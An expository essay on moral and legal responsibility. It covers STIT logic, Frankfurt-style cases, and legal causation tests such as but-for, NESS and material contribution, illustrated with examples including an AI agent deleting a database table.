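This rules out cases in which two agents each do enough to produce a harm. Naumov and Tao (2023), in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games*, take up an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, Company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. The verdict depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill them:

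| Amount that kills the fish | Who saw to their death? | Who could have prevented it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | neither | both |
| 80 kg | A | A |
| 50 kg | both | neither |

Naumov and Tao call the relation in the last column *counterfactual responsibility*. When the agents know all the relevant facts, it is the same as Ramírez Abarca's passive causal responsibility. For active responsibility, he requires a company to appear in both columns. So under his definitions, neither company is responsible at 50 kg, although each dumped enough to kill the fish.

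Naumov and Tao also ask whether one can define either notion in terms of the other. Counterfactual responsibility for A turns out to be equivalent to

A ∧ [a dstit]¬[a dstit]¬A.

In words, A happened and the agent refrained from preventing it. To see why, suppose that A happened and that the agent had an option guaranteeing ¬A. The option it took contains a history on which A is true, so by taking it the agent made sure that it was not seeing to ¬A. This was not settled, because it would have seen to ¬A by taking the other option. Conversely, if the agent refrained from seeing to ¬A, then by the second clause of the deliberative operator it had an option guaranteeing ¬A.

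Conversely, Naumov and Tao use two small games to prove that seeing to an outcome cannot be defined in terms of counterfactual responsibility and prior knowledge. In both games, Alice has three actions. Action x always produces p, and action z may or may not. Action y works like x in one game and like z in the other. If Alice takes y and p results, she has seen to p only in the game where y always produces it. But every statement built from counterfactual responsibility and Alice's prior knowledge has the same truth value in both games. A reviewer who has established only what the parties knew beforehand and what they could have prevented therefore cannot deduce whether anyone guaranteed the outcome, and needs separate evidence about which outcomes the chosen action left open.

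When agents are uncertain, Naumov and Tao add a knowledge condition to both notions. An agent sees to an outcome only if it knows, as it acts, that its action guarantees the outcome. It is counterfactually responsible only if it knew beforehand which action would prevent the outcome. Suppose 80 kg is in fact enough to kill the fish. If Company A thinks the figure may be 120 kg, it does not know that its own 100 kg will kill them, so it does not see to their death. But it knows that holding back would save them, so it is counterfactually responsible. If it instead thinks the figure may be 50 kg, it knows that its 100 kg will kill the fish, so it sees to their death. But it is not counterfactually responsible, because it does not know that holding back would save them, since the other company's 60 kg might kill them anyway.

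Their firing squad example shows how easily uncertainty can remove responsibility. Each member who shoots sees to the prisoner's death, though none could have prevented it alone. If one rifle holds a blank and nobody knows which, no member knows that his shot will kill, and none is responsible in either sense. An operator could get the same effect by telling several AI agents that one of their delete commands, picked at random, will do nothing.

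Responsibility also depends on when an agent knows something. In *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014) distinguish what an agent knows before it chooses, after it has chosen but before it learns what others chose, and after all choices are public. They use these distinctions to analyse guilt, pride and moral approval, and extend the analysis to groups. Following them, Ramírez Abarca limits both active and passive responsibility to outcomes the agent could have avoided. Reviewers read the log when all choices are public, so they can easily credit the agent with knowledge it could not have had at noon.

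### Four levels of praise and blame

Responsibility for an outcome calls for praise or blame only if the outcome matters. Ramírez Abarca points out that nobody asks who left a particular footprint on a busy road. To represent what matters, he gives each history a number for how good it is and ranks an agent's options by these numbers. One option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do. An agent *objectively* ought to see to A if A holds under all the agent's best options, given the facts. It *subjectively* ought to see to A if A holds under all the options that are best when compared across every situation the agent cannot tell apart from its own.

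This gives four levels. Suppose the obligation is to keep the original table, and the backup is either sound, in which case the load is sure to work, or corrupt.

| Level | Objectively ought to keep it? | Subjectively ought to? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | The backup is corrupt and the agent knows it |
| 2 | no | yes | The backup is sound but the agent cannot tell, and nobody needs the space |
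| 3 | yes | no | The backup is corrupt but the agent cannot tell, and the space is valuable |
| 4 | no | no | The backup is sound, the agent knows it, and nobody needs the space |

Praise for meeting the obligation and blame for breaking it are highest at level 1, and level 4 calls for neither. Within a level, blame increases from causal to informational to motivational responsibility. Ramírez Abarca illustrates this with a driver who fails to stop for children at a crossing. The driver deserves little or no blame if a hacker has swapped the brake and the accelerator, more if a gunman is threatening the driver's family to make the driver keep going, and most if the driver simply intends to keep going.

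Level 2 ranks above level 3, so an agent that takes a pointless risk without destroying the data is more blameworthy than one that destroys it unknowingly. That is reasonable for blame, though the data's owner may disagree.

A more serious problem is that the subjective ranking ignores probability. At level 3, deleting is better if the backup is sound and worse if it is corrupt, so neither option ranks above the other. This holds even if the agent is 99% sure that the backup is corrupt, so deleting the table would still break no subjective obligation.

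Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore add an obligation based on belief, which requires the agent to choose an option with the highest expected value. The thesis applies it to a well-known puzzle in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as floodwater rises. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. If the rescuers are 91% sure that the miners are in shaft A, blocking it saves 9.1 miners on average, so they ought to block it. With even odds, blocking either shaft would save five on average, so they ought to leave both open.

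### Frankfurt's objection

Under most of these definitions, an agent is not responsible for what it could not have avoided. The 2022 version lacks this condition, and Naumov and Tao's definition of seeing to an outcome under uncertainty requires only that the agent did not know the outcome was unavoidable. Under their definition, a person who shoots a terminally ill victim without knowing that the victim is about to die anyway sees to the death.

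In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged the principle of alternate possibilities, the assumption that responsibility requires an alternative. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform an action and can make him do it, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides for his own reasons to perform the action, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

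The database agent could be in Jones's position. Suppose the backup is corrupt and a monitoring program would replace any question from the agent with a delete command. The agent deletes the table on its own, so the monitor does nothing. The data are gone on every history through noon, so the loss was settled and the agent did not see to it. It is not passively responsible either, because it could not have saved the data. It seems wrong that an inactive monitor should clear the agent of responsibility. Naumov and Tao's definition avoids this result if the agent knew that the backup was corrupt but did not know about the monitor.

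One reply describes the outcome more finely. The loss of the data was settled, but it was not settled that the agent would delete the table without interference, and the agent saw to that. STIT suits this reply because what an agent sees to depends on exactly how the outcome is specified. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls such remaining alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they are substantial enough to support responsibility. The reply also leaves the agent responsible for deleting the table without interference, but not for the loss of the data, which is the harm that matters to the owner.

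Robert Kane and David Widerker ask how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, it was already fixed, and anyone who thinks responsibility requires an open choice will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign guarantees nothing, Jones could still have decided otherwise. For an AI agent, the monitor could get a perfect sign by running a copy of the model on the same input and seed. But then the agent had only one possible output at noon even without the monitor, which is the determinism objection again. A monitor without the seed has to wait for the draw, and by then the agent has already produced one of two outputs that were open to it.

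A defender of the principle can also limit its scope. Gary Watson argues that the demand for an alternative comes from the kind of blame that holds people to account, and does not apply to criticism of a person's character.

Frankfurt's case counts most against the claim that an agent must see to an outcome to be responsible for it. It does not affect the claim that an agent who sees to an outcome has brought it about, because the objection is that STIT attributes too little responsibility in this case rather than too much.

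### Knowledge and intention in a language model

The informational and motivational categories apply to an AI system only if something in the system can count as knowledge or intention. In these logics, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation it cannot tell apart from its own. For a language model, one could treat two situations as indistinguishable if they give the model exactly the same input. The database agent then knows the backup is corrupt if its input includes a reliable error message to that effect.

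A reviewer can check this in the log, but the standard attributes too much knowledge to the agent. The agent would count as knowing every logical consequence of its input, and as knowing about a warning on line 9,000 that had no influence on what it did. This is closer to what the agent should have known, and so to negligence.

The Utrecht thesis *Interpretation STIT Logic* replaces the knowledge operator with one for an agent "acting as if" something holds. Reviewers can test for this in a language model by running it many times on altered input. Suppose the agent deletes the table in 97% of runs, whether or not its input includes the warning. Then the warning made no difference, and the agent acted as if the backup were sound. That does not make it ignorant, however, and a person who ignores a warning has a weaker excuse than one who never received it.

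Intention is harder to handle because Ramírez Abarca's logic assumes that an agent's intentions never conflict and that it always knows what they are. Neither assumption is safe for a language model, which may have instructions both to free space by any means and to lose nothing, and which may explain an action with a reason that played no part in producing it. Martela's 2025 findings support ascribing intentions to generative AI agents in general, but a reviewer cannot use them to identify the intention behind a particular deletion. The stricter test in *The Pragmatist Approach* (2026) is for free will, whereas the intention operator requires only that the agent have an aim.

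Altering the agent's input may also help reveal its aim. If the agent stops deleting the table when the input no longer shows that the disk is nearly full, it was probably trying to free space. If it stops when the input shows that the backup is sound, data loss itself may have been the aim.

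## How does the law decide what caused a harm?

Like the logicians, courts distinguish between bringing about a harm and being to blame for it, but they have their own tests for who brought it about. A claimant who wants compensation must normally prove *factual causation*, which means that the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm. A separate requirement, scope of liability, limits which of the resulting harms the defendant is liable for. Older judgments often conflate the two under phrases such as "legal cause". Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, blame this habit for much of the confusion in the field, since it mixes the question of what happened with the question of what the defendant ought to pay for.

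The usual test of factual causation is the *but-for test*. Conduct is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. This is the main rule in section 26 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of American law on civil wrongs that courts often follow but do not have to. The conduct need not be the only cause. When the agent deletes the table and the backup then fails, both events are but-for causes of the loss, because the data would have survived if either one had not happened.

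The standard English illustration is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968). Three night watchmen began vomiting after drinking tea and went to a hospital's casualty department. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's summary, the doctor on duty was unwell and did not see them, but told the nurse to send them home to their own doctors. One of the men died of arsenic poisoning, and his widow sued. The court found that the hospital had been negligent, but that the man would have died even if it had admitted him, because nobody could have given him the antidote in time. The widow lost because the negligence was not a cause of his death.

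### The comparison with due care

In a negligence case, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken due care. The judge in *Barnett* therefore did not ask whether the hospital could have done anything to save the man. A doctor waiting at the door with the antidote might have saved him, but due care did not require that.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent delete tables and carelessly skips the nightly test of its backups. The next morning, the backup becomes corrupt at 11:30, the agent deletes the table at noon, and the data are lost. If the company had run the test, the backup would have passed and the agent would still have deleted the table, so skipping the test did not cause the loss. The data would have survived if the company had never used the agent, but that matters only if using it was careless. If the backup had been corrupt for a week,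 the test would have revealed the problem, and skipping it probably would be a but-for cause.

Under the deliberative operator, any alternative that might avoid the outcome counts, but a negligence court considers only the careful one and must decide what it looks like. Wright and Puppe mention a driver who is ten miles an hour over the speed limit. If he had not been speeding, he might have been driving at the limit or playing golf. The practical solution is to change only the wrongful feature of the conduct, so the court imagines him driving at the limit. Wright and Puppe regard a causal link between the wrongful feature and the harm as a fundamental requirement. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that English and American courts only occasionally excuse a defendant because this link is missing, and do so inconsistently.

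The comparison can also be hard to make. The encyclopedia discusses a sailor who falls from a tugboat and drowns after someone culpably destroyed the life preserver. To apply the but-for test, a court must decide whether anyone would have thought to throw the life preserver, whether it would have landed near enough, and whether the sailor would have reached it.

### Two fires and one house

The but-for test gives the wrong answer in cases of what lawyers call *overdetermination*, where each of two or more causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. Because the house would have burned down even if one of the fires had never started, neither fire is a but-for cause, and under the test the owner cannot recover damages from anyone.

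In a case of *preemption*, one fire burns the house down before the other arrives. Again, neither fire is a but-for cause, although it seems obvious that only the first destroyed the house.

One way to rescue the test is to describe the harm in more detail, but enough detail can turn anything into a cause. With only one fire, perhaps the house would not have burned down at exactly that time or left exactly that pattern of debris. But Wright and Puppe point out that if the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, then whatever put the hat there contributed to the injury. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, note that a pedestrian's gravity slightly alters the path of a passing bullet, and so contributes to the exact way the victim dies.

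American courts took a different approach. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire the railway was responsible for had merged with another, and Minnesota's highest court held the railway liable because its fire was a "material element" in the destruction. The first two Restatements turned this idea into a "substantial factor" test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this test avoids the problem mainly because it has so little content, which leaves judges and juries to rely on their intuitions about causes. The third Restatement dropped the test. Garmisa (2021) reports that the reasons for dropping it persuaded the highest court of Massachusetts to use the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

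The third Restatement has a special rule for merged fires in section 27, which Open Casebook's *Causation in Fact* reprints. An act is a factual cause if it would have been a but-for cause of the same harm, at the same time, in the absence of the other acts. If the first fire had been the only one, the house would have survived without it, so the first fire is a cause. The same reasoning makes the second fire a cause too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts almost always hold a defendant liable even when the other sufficient cause was a natural event.

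Section 27 does not fit every case of this kind. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton imagines twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen would have been enough. No individual's push was necessary, and no individual could have moved the bus alone, so each push fails the but-for test even if we imagine away the other nineteen. The blog post *The law of causation* describes how the UK Supreme Court used this example to explain the limits of the but-for test in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), a case about whether insurers had to cover business losses from the COVID-19 pandemic.

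### The NESS test

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that a cause must be necessary only in a weaker sense. They drew on John Stuart Mill, who held that an effect follows from a whole set of conditions, though we usually call just one of them the cause. For Hart and Honoré, a condition is causally relevant if it is needed to complete a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the result. Richard Wright developed the idea in 1985 and named it the *NESS test*, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Ingeborg Puppe had reached much the same view independently in Germany in 1980.

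The test has three steps:

1. List the conditions that were actually present, including the conduct in question.
2. Find a set of these conditions, with the conduct among them, that was sufficient for the harm.
3. Take the conduct out of the set. If the remaining conditions are not sufficient, the conduct was a cause.

When the two fires merge, one sufficient set contains the first fire, oxygen, dry fuel, a house in the fire's path and the absence of firefighters. The other conditions in this set would not be enough to burn the house down without the first fire, so the first fire is a cause. The second fire is a cause for the same reason, since replacing the first fire with the second gives another sufficient set. Each set can leave out the other fire, even though that fire happened, because the set is sufficient without it.

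In the preemption case, the late fire fails the test because any sufficient set containing it must also include a house still standing when the fire arrives, and no house was standing by then. In the bus case, any thirteen of the people form a sufficient set but twelve do not, so everyone who pushed is a cause under the test.

The test also gives verdicts on Naumov and Tao's river, into which Company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant and Company B 60 kg:

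| Amount that kills the fish | But-for causes | NESS causes |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B | A and B |
| 80 kg | A | A, and on Wright's view also B |
| 50 kg | neither | A and B |

The middle row is controversial. Company A's 100 kg is enough alone, so B's 60 kg seems to add nothing. Wright replies that A did dump at least 20 kg, and that this 20 kg and B's 60 kg form a sufficient set in which B's share is necessary. Puppe rejects describing A's contribution this way when it was enough alone. Courts do not consistently impose liability for the smaller contribution in such cases.

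Fumerton and Kress have a deeper objection, based on one of Wright's own examples. A ship cannot reach port because a bridge has collapsed into the river ahead of it. Further along, a second bridge has collapsed. Wright held that only the first collapse caused the delay, because the ship never got as far as the second. But the second collapse blocked the only route to port, and it lay between the ship and port. Given the laws of nature, these facts are sufficient for the ship's failure to arrive, and they would not be if the second bridge had stood. So the second collapse seems to pass the NESS test.

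The underlying problem is that one fact can guarantee another without causing it. One could require the set to be *causally* sufficient, but Fumerton and Kress argue that this would explain causation in terms of causation.

Wright and Puppe accept that a guarantee is not enough for causation, and hold that every condition in the relevant causal law must actually have been met. In their example, a woman swallows a lethal poison that has no antidote, and somebody cuts off her head before the poison has worked. The poison guaranteed that she would die within hours, but it did not cause her death, because the conditions for death by poisoning were never all met. Wright and Puppe reject the charge of circularity and, following Mill, understand causal laws as the simplest set of exceptionless regularities that we can establish by observation and experiment.

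Philosophers may doubt that this separates causal laws from other regularities without assuming what causation is. The difficulty is less serious in court, where a pathologist needs no theory of causation to testify that the poison had not yet taken effect. But the court's answer then depends largely on the evidence about how she died, and the NESS test mainly organises that evidence.

### A cause need not make the harm certain

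The defendant's conduct can pass the NESS test without having guaranteed the harm, because the test requires only that the whole set of conditions was sufficient, and the set can include events that happened after the conduct. In the original database case, the deletion, the backup's failure and the absence of any other copy are together sufficient for the loss, but the other two conditions are not sufficient without the deletion. The deletion therefore passes the NESS test as well as the but-for test, even though the loss was not yet guaranteed at noon.

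Both tests concern what happened on the particular occasion. A court does not ask whether the same act would always lead to the same harm, or whether the harm was bound to follow when the defendant acted.

In an example from Fumerton and Kress, Jones plants a bomb that will explode when a radioactive element with a half-life of a thousand years decays. It explodes after five minutes. If the trigger were a single atom, the chance of this would be about one in 150 million, yet nobody would expect a judge to find that Jones did not cause the damage. The but-for test gives the right answer. The NESS test has more trouble if the decay is truly random, because then no set of earlier conditions was sufficient for the explosion. Puppe suggests that in such cases it is enough for an act to have raised the objective probability of the harm. Wright objects that this would make every act that increases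 the risk of a harm a cause of that harm when it occurs.

Courts do seem to consider whether an act made the harm more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a defendant whose act did not raise the probability of the harm is not liable, even if the harm would not have occurred without the act. But making a harm more probable is a far weaker requirement than making it certain.

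### Proof

In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove causation beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case in England or the United States, the claimant usually has to show only that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. A claimant who meets this standard normally recovers full damages, and one who falls just short gets nothing.

The leading English example is *Hotson*, which the House of Lords decided in 1987. A boy injured his hip in a fall, and a hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the boy would have been permanently disabled even with prompt treatment, and awarded him a quarter of the full damages for the chance he had lost. The House of Lords overturned the award. As the Law Gazette explains, a patient must prove that proper care would probably have led to a better result, not just that they lost a chance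 of one.

Often the only evidence is statistical. Suppose that a disease affects 10 in every 1,000 people, but 30 in every 1,000 of those exposed to a certain chemical. Of the 30 exposed people who fall ill, about 10 would have done so anyway and 20 would not. If nothing else distinguishes them, the probability that the chemical caused a particular person's illness is 20/30, or 67%. In general, if exposure multiplies the risk by R, the probability is

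(R − 1) / R.

This exceeds 50% only if R is greater than 2. According to a 2005 draft of the American Law Institute's Restatement, American courts therefore tend to let a jury decide the question when exposure more than doubles the risk. Evidence about the individual claimant can change the probability. If half of the 10 background cases are due to smoking and the claimant has never smoked, only 5 remain relevant, and the probability rises to 20/25, or 80%. The draft also states that the calculation works only if the study found a genuine causal effect and the claimant resembles its participants.

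Wright and Puppe object to treating such a figure as proof when the process is deterministic, because the figure describes a group and the court has to form a belief about what happened to one person. A purely statistical rule also has odd results. If the chemical triples the risk, all 30 exposed patients win, including the 10 who would have fallen ill anyway. If it raises the risk by half, 15 exposed patients fall ill and all of them lose, although the chemical made 5 of them ill.

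Courts have therefore relaxed the rules in some cases where ordinary proof is impossible. One relaxation covers harms that build up from several sources. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker developed a lung disease from inhaling silica dust, only some of which was due to his employer's breach of duty. He could not prove that he would have stayed healthy without the dust from the breach, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that this dust had made a *material contribution* to the disease. In *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board*, a patient blamed his complications on a negligent delay in treatment. The trial judge awarded him only $2,000, for extra suffering, because he had not proved that the delay caused the complications. In 2016 the Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, held that the delay had materially contributed to the worsening infection that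 injured him, and upheld a later award of $60,000.

Courts also relax the usual test for causation when scientific evidence is insufficient to identify the source of a harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held each employer liable for having materially increased the risk. This exception is limited to special circumstances, and increasing a risk does not normally count as causing the harm.

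The Third Restatement instead shifts the burden of proof in some cases. Suppose two hunters carelessly fire towards a hiker, one bullet hits him, and nobody can tell whose it was. If the hiker sues both, each hunter must prove that the bullet was not his. Some courts have made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. Wright and Puppe accept such rules as second-best justice, as long as courts admit they are departing from proof of causation and do not present a probability as proof.

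Civil-law countries, whose law rests mainly on codes, often handle these problems differently. The French civil code, like many others, contains no test of factual causation. Where English-speaking courts speak of a "material contribution", civil-law courts more often presume causation or reverse the burden of proof. German lawyers have a formula for the two fires, which counts each of several conditions as a cause if removing only one of them would not have prevented the harm but removing all of them would have. In many civil-law countries, legal scholars hold that a civil claimant must meet the same high standard of proof as a criminal prosecutor, although Wright and Puppe suspect that judges accept less in practice.

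## Where do guaranteeing and causing come apart?

In the original database case, the deletion passes both the but-for test and the NESS test, although it did not guarantee the data loss. An act can also guarantee an outcome without causing it, as in Wright and Puppe's example of the poisoned woman whose head somebody cuts off. A reviewer who treats "saw to it" as a synonym for "caused it" will therefore miss some causes and wrongly count other acts as causes.

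### A shooting that somebody could have stopped

Canavotto gives a simple example of a cause that guarantees nothing. Alice shoots Dan dead. Beth, a bystander, could have saved him by hitting Alice's arm, but she stands still, petrified with fear. In the simplest STIT model, both women choose at the same moment, and each combination of their choices gives one history:

| | Beth stands still | Beth hits Alice's arm |
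|---|---|---|
| **Alice shoots** | Dan dies | Dan lives |
| **Alice does not shoot** | Dan lives | Dan lives |

Alice's option of shooting contains both histories in the first row. Dan survives in one of them, so shooting does not guarantee his death, and Alice does not see to it. Beth does not see to it either, because Dan survives if she stands still and Alice does not shoot. Only Alice and Beth together see to his death.

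Canavotto remarks that a jury would certainly disagree, since Alice pulled the trigger. Her shot passes both legal tests of causation. Beth's failure to move also passes them, although the law generally holds a bystander liable only if she had a duty to act.

The verdict on Alice follows from the independence of agents. Suppose agent b has an option that guarantees that A is false.

1. By independence, at least one history lies both in that option and in the option that agent a takes.
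2. A is false on that history.
3. So a's choice does not guarantee A, and a does not see to A.

So nobody sees to an outcome that another agent could have blocked at that moment. This holds however unlikely the other agent was to act, and even if they did not notice there was anything to block. The block can also be unreliable. If hitting Alice's arm would divert only one shot in ten, there would still be a history on which she shoots and Dan lives.

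### An engineer with a cancel button

In the version of the database case where the backup is already corrupt at noon, the AI agent sees to the loss of the data if it deletes the table. A variant adds an engineer with a button that cancels any delete command sent at that moment. In this variant, the agent deletes the table, the engineer does not press the button, and the data are lost.

This case has the same structure as that of Alice and Beth. The data are lost only if the agent deletes them and the engineer does not cancel, so the agent's choice no longer guarantees the loss, and the agent does not see to it that the data are lost. Yet the agent sent the same command as before, nobody pressed the cancel button, and the result was the same.

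An AI system sees to a harm only if nobody was able to stop it, so working human oversight removes the system's STIT responsibility for exactly the harms the oversight is meant to stop. A company could exploit this by installing a cancel button and never asking anyone to watch for deletions, because responsibility in basic STIT depends on which options the engineer had, not on what she knew. But if she was asleep, her choice was vacuous, and the system did see to the loss. The verdict on the system therefore depends on whether an engineer who did nothing was awake, which is odd.

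The agent is still passively responsible, since the data were lost and it could have guaranteed their survival by asking first. But the engineer is passively responsible too, because pressing the button would also have guaranteed their survival. The label "passive" also does not suit the agent very well. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), which defines responsibility in a logic of finite sequences of events, equates active responsibility with the deliberative operator. It describes active responsibility as making something happen and passive responsibility as merely letting it happen. On that description, the agent merely let the data be lost, and Alice merely let Dan die.

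### Harms that need two contributions

Sometimes no single act is enough for the harm. In another of Canavotto's examples, Alice and Carl push Dan, who falls down a cliff and dies. Neither push alone would have made him fall, so neither Alice nor Carl sees to his death, although each could have prevented it by not pushing.

In another case, Alice and Carl both shoot Dan at once, and either shot would have killed him. Each of them sees to his death, but neither could have prevented it. Canavotto reports that moral philosophers have found it plausible that Alice is more responsible for the shooting than for the push, and also plausible that she is less responsible. The reason for the first answer is that by shooting she ensured that Dan would die, so his death was entirely her fault. The reason for the second is that he would have died whatever she did, whereas at the cliff she could have saved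 him. The deliberative operator favours the first answer, but only because its definition requires a guarantee, which is no reason to think that ensuring a death matters more than being able to prevent it.

Now suppose three people, Alice, Beth and Carl, all push Dan off the cliff, and any two pushes would have been enough to kill him. No individual is actively responsible, because no one's push guarantees his death, or even passively responsible, because no one could have saved him by holding back. Yet all three pushes pass the NESS test, and any two of the three people together see to his death.

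### Harms left to chance

When a harm depends on luck, adding people to the group does not produce a group that guarantees it. In Sergot's example, an agent moves a precious vase outdoors and it gets wet in the rain. Neither the agent nor any group, however large, sees to it that the vase gets wet, because no combination of choices can make it rain.

Sergot then adds a second agent, who could also have carried the vase outdoors but left it alone. The first agent can no longer guarantee that the vase stays dry, because if it leaves the vase indoors, the second agent might carry it out into the rain. So the first agent is not passively responsible either, at least if passive responsibility requires an option that would have guaranteed the opposite outcome.

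We get the ordinary verdict only if we hold fixed what the second agent actually did. Given that the second agent left the vase alone, the first agent could have kept it dry. Sergot considers it too weak to ask only whether things *might* have turned out differently if the first agent had acted differently, although that test would be simpler. By that test, the agent would also be responsible for the rain, since it might not have rained if the agent had left the vase indoors.

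The problem also affects machines whose actions can fail. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two autonomous vehicles approaching a junction in snow. They crash unless at least one stops. A vehicle that brakes may still fail to stop, with a probability of 20% for the first vehicle and 60% for the second. Suppose neither brakes and they crash. Neither saw to the crash, because the other might have braked and stopped. Neither could have guaranteed avoiding the crash, because its own brakes might have failed.

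Mu and Najib instead give each vehicle a share of the responsibility, based on how much its conduct raised the probability of a crash:

| Vehicles that do not brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.12 |
| only the first | 0.60 |
| only the second | 0.20 |
| both | 1 |

If the second vehicle brakes, the first one's failure to brake raises the probability by 0.48, from 0.12 to 0.60. If the second does not brake, the increase is 0.80, from 0.20 to 1. The first vehicle's share is the average of these two increases, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second vehicle 0.24. The first has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares total 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that would have existed even if both had braked.

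These shares seem closer to what most people would say than a verdict that neither vehicle saw to the crash. But they depend on the failure rates, which a reviewer might not know, and they measure how much each vehicle added to the risk rather than what actually happened. STIT itself can also include probabilities. In *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*, Streit uses a probabilistic version of the logic to argue that two prominent proposals for dividing responsibility among several agents only seem to conflict.

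### Guarantees that are not causes

Suppose the poison in Wright and Puppe's example was certain to kill the woman by midnight. Then the poisoner saw to it that she would be dead by midnight. The person who later beheaded her did not, because her death by midnight was already settled. But under the NESS test, only the beheading caused her death.

In that case the two acts happen one after the other. Sergot's example of the jumper, who is certain to die if he jumps, and the screamer shows what can go wrong when a model puts two acts at the same moment. The same model fits three stories about the second person:

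- She is a sniper, who can shoot the man only if he jumps.
- She is an onlooker, who may scream in alarm, but only if he jumps.
- She may scream, and her scream always makes him jump.

The model has three histories, in which nobody acts, only the man acts, or both people act. He dies in the last two. If the second person acts, her option contains only the history in which both act, so it guarantees his death, which was not already settled. She therefore sees to it that he dies in every story. That is reasonable if her scream made him jump, and perhaps if she shot him, but it is absurd if she was only an onlooker.

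The model cannot separate the stories because it records only which combinations of acts are possible, and not which act depends on the other.

The model violates independence, since the onlooker cannot act unless the man jumps. Standard STIT therefore excludes it, but putting the acts in order can restore independence. If the jump comes first, the onlooker no longer sees to the death. If the scream comes first and always makes the man jump, the onlooker sees to his death and the man does not. But Sergot warns that ordering the acts is "not a panacea", because we sometimes treat successive acts as simultaneous.

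Logs can also lead to this mistake. Suppose a monitoring program writes an alert whenever the AI agent deletes a table that has no valid backup, and the log records times only to the nearest second. The deletion and the alert may then have the same timestamp. A reviewer who models them as simultaneous will conclude that the monitor saw to the loss by writing the alert.

### Bystanders in a group

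Under the definition of group choice, if a group sees to an outcome, so does every larger group that contains it. Adding a member can only rule out more histories, so an outcome that the smaller group guaranteed is still guaranteed. If the AI agent sees to the loss of the data while a clerk in another building sends an invoice, then the agent and the clerk, as a group, also see to the loss. A finding that a team saw to some harm therefore does not show that any particular member contributed to it.

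Belnap and Perloff dealt with this by looking for the smallest groups that guarantee the outcome. In Sergot's account of the idea, anyone in at least one of these groups is a contributor, and everyone else is a "mere bystander". If any two of three people can detonate a bomb by pressing their buttons, and all three press, each pair is one of the smallest groups, so all three people are contributors. In the database case, the smallest group is the agent alone, so the clerk is a mere bystander.

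Beth, however, is not a bystander in this sense, because Alice's shot guarantees Dan's death only if Beth stands still. The smallest group that guarantees the death therefore contains both women, and the definition counts them equally as contributors, although Alice fired a gun and Beth froze. The same is true of the AI agent and the engineer who did not press the button. Similarly, in Sergot's analysis of the 2016 Brexit referendum, the people who abstained contributed to the vote to leave the European Union along with those who voted for it.

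### What comes along with an outcome

An agent that sees to an outcome also sees to all of its logical consequences except those that were already settled. If the agent's choice guarantees A, and A implies B, then B is also true on every history in the option the agent took.

Many of these consequences have little to do with what the agent did. For example, the AI agent that deletes the table also sees to it that either the table is gone or it is raining in Lisbon at 12:10, provided that it might not have rained there.

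Combining the agent's work with someone else's is more likely to mislead. If the backup was already corrupt at noon, the agent did not see to it that the backup was corrupt. But the agent did see to it that the table was gone *and* the backup was corrupt, because deleting the table guaranteed this combination and asking first would have avoided it. A report could therefore correctly state that the agent saw to it that the company had neither a table nor a usable backup, even though someone else had ruined the backup a week earlier.

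In STIT logic, an agent also sees to the side effects that her action guarantees. Canavotto imagines that the sound of Alice's shot is enough to make Beth faint. Alice then sees to it that Beth faints, although Canavotto thinks that intuitively she is not responsible for it, perhaps because Beth's fainting has nothing to do with the aim of shooting Dan. The shot did cause Beth to faint, so the question is which effects a person should answer for, and lawyers would treat that under scope of liability.

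### The last person who could have stopped it

So far Alice and Beth have acted at the same moment. Suppose instead that Alice's shot is already settled, and only Beth can still save Dan, by hitting Alice's arm. If Beth stands still, she guarantees Dan's death. His death was not already settled, because she could have prevented it, so Beth sees to it.

Alice does not see to Dan's death. She has only one option at this moment, and any choice she may have made earlier did not guarantee his death, because Beth could still save him. Putting the acts in order therefore makes the result worse. When they were simultaneous, neither woman alone saw to the death, but now Beth, the frightened bystander, is the only one who does, even though Alice is the killer.

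Canavotto discusses this case as a problem for her own, more refined definitions, which give the same result. She replies that the story leaves out how Alice came to have no choice but to shoot, and that dealing with this would require a theory of acts over time. She also thinks that Beth may well be causally responsible, which would not by itself make her blameworthy. Both points are fair, but even if we complete the story by supposing that Alice decided to shoot a second earlier, she still would not have seen to Dan's death under STIT's definition.

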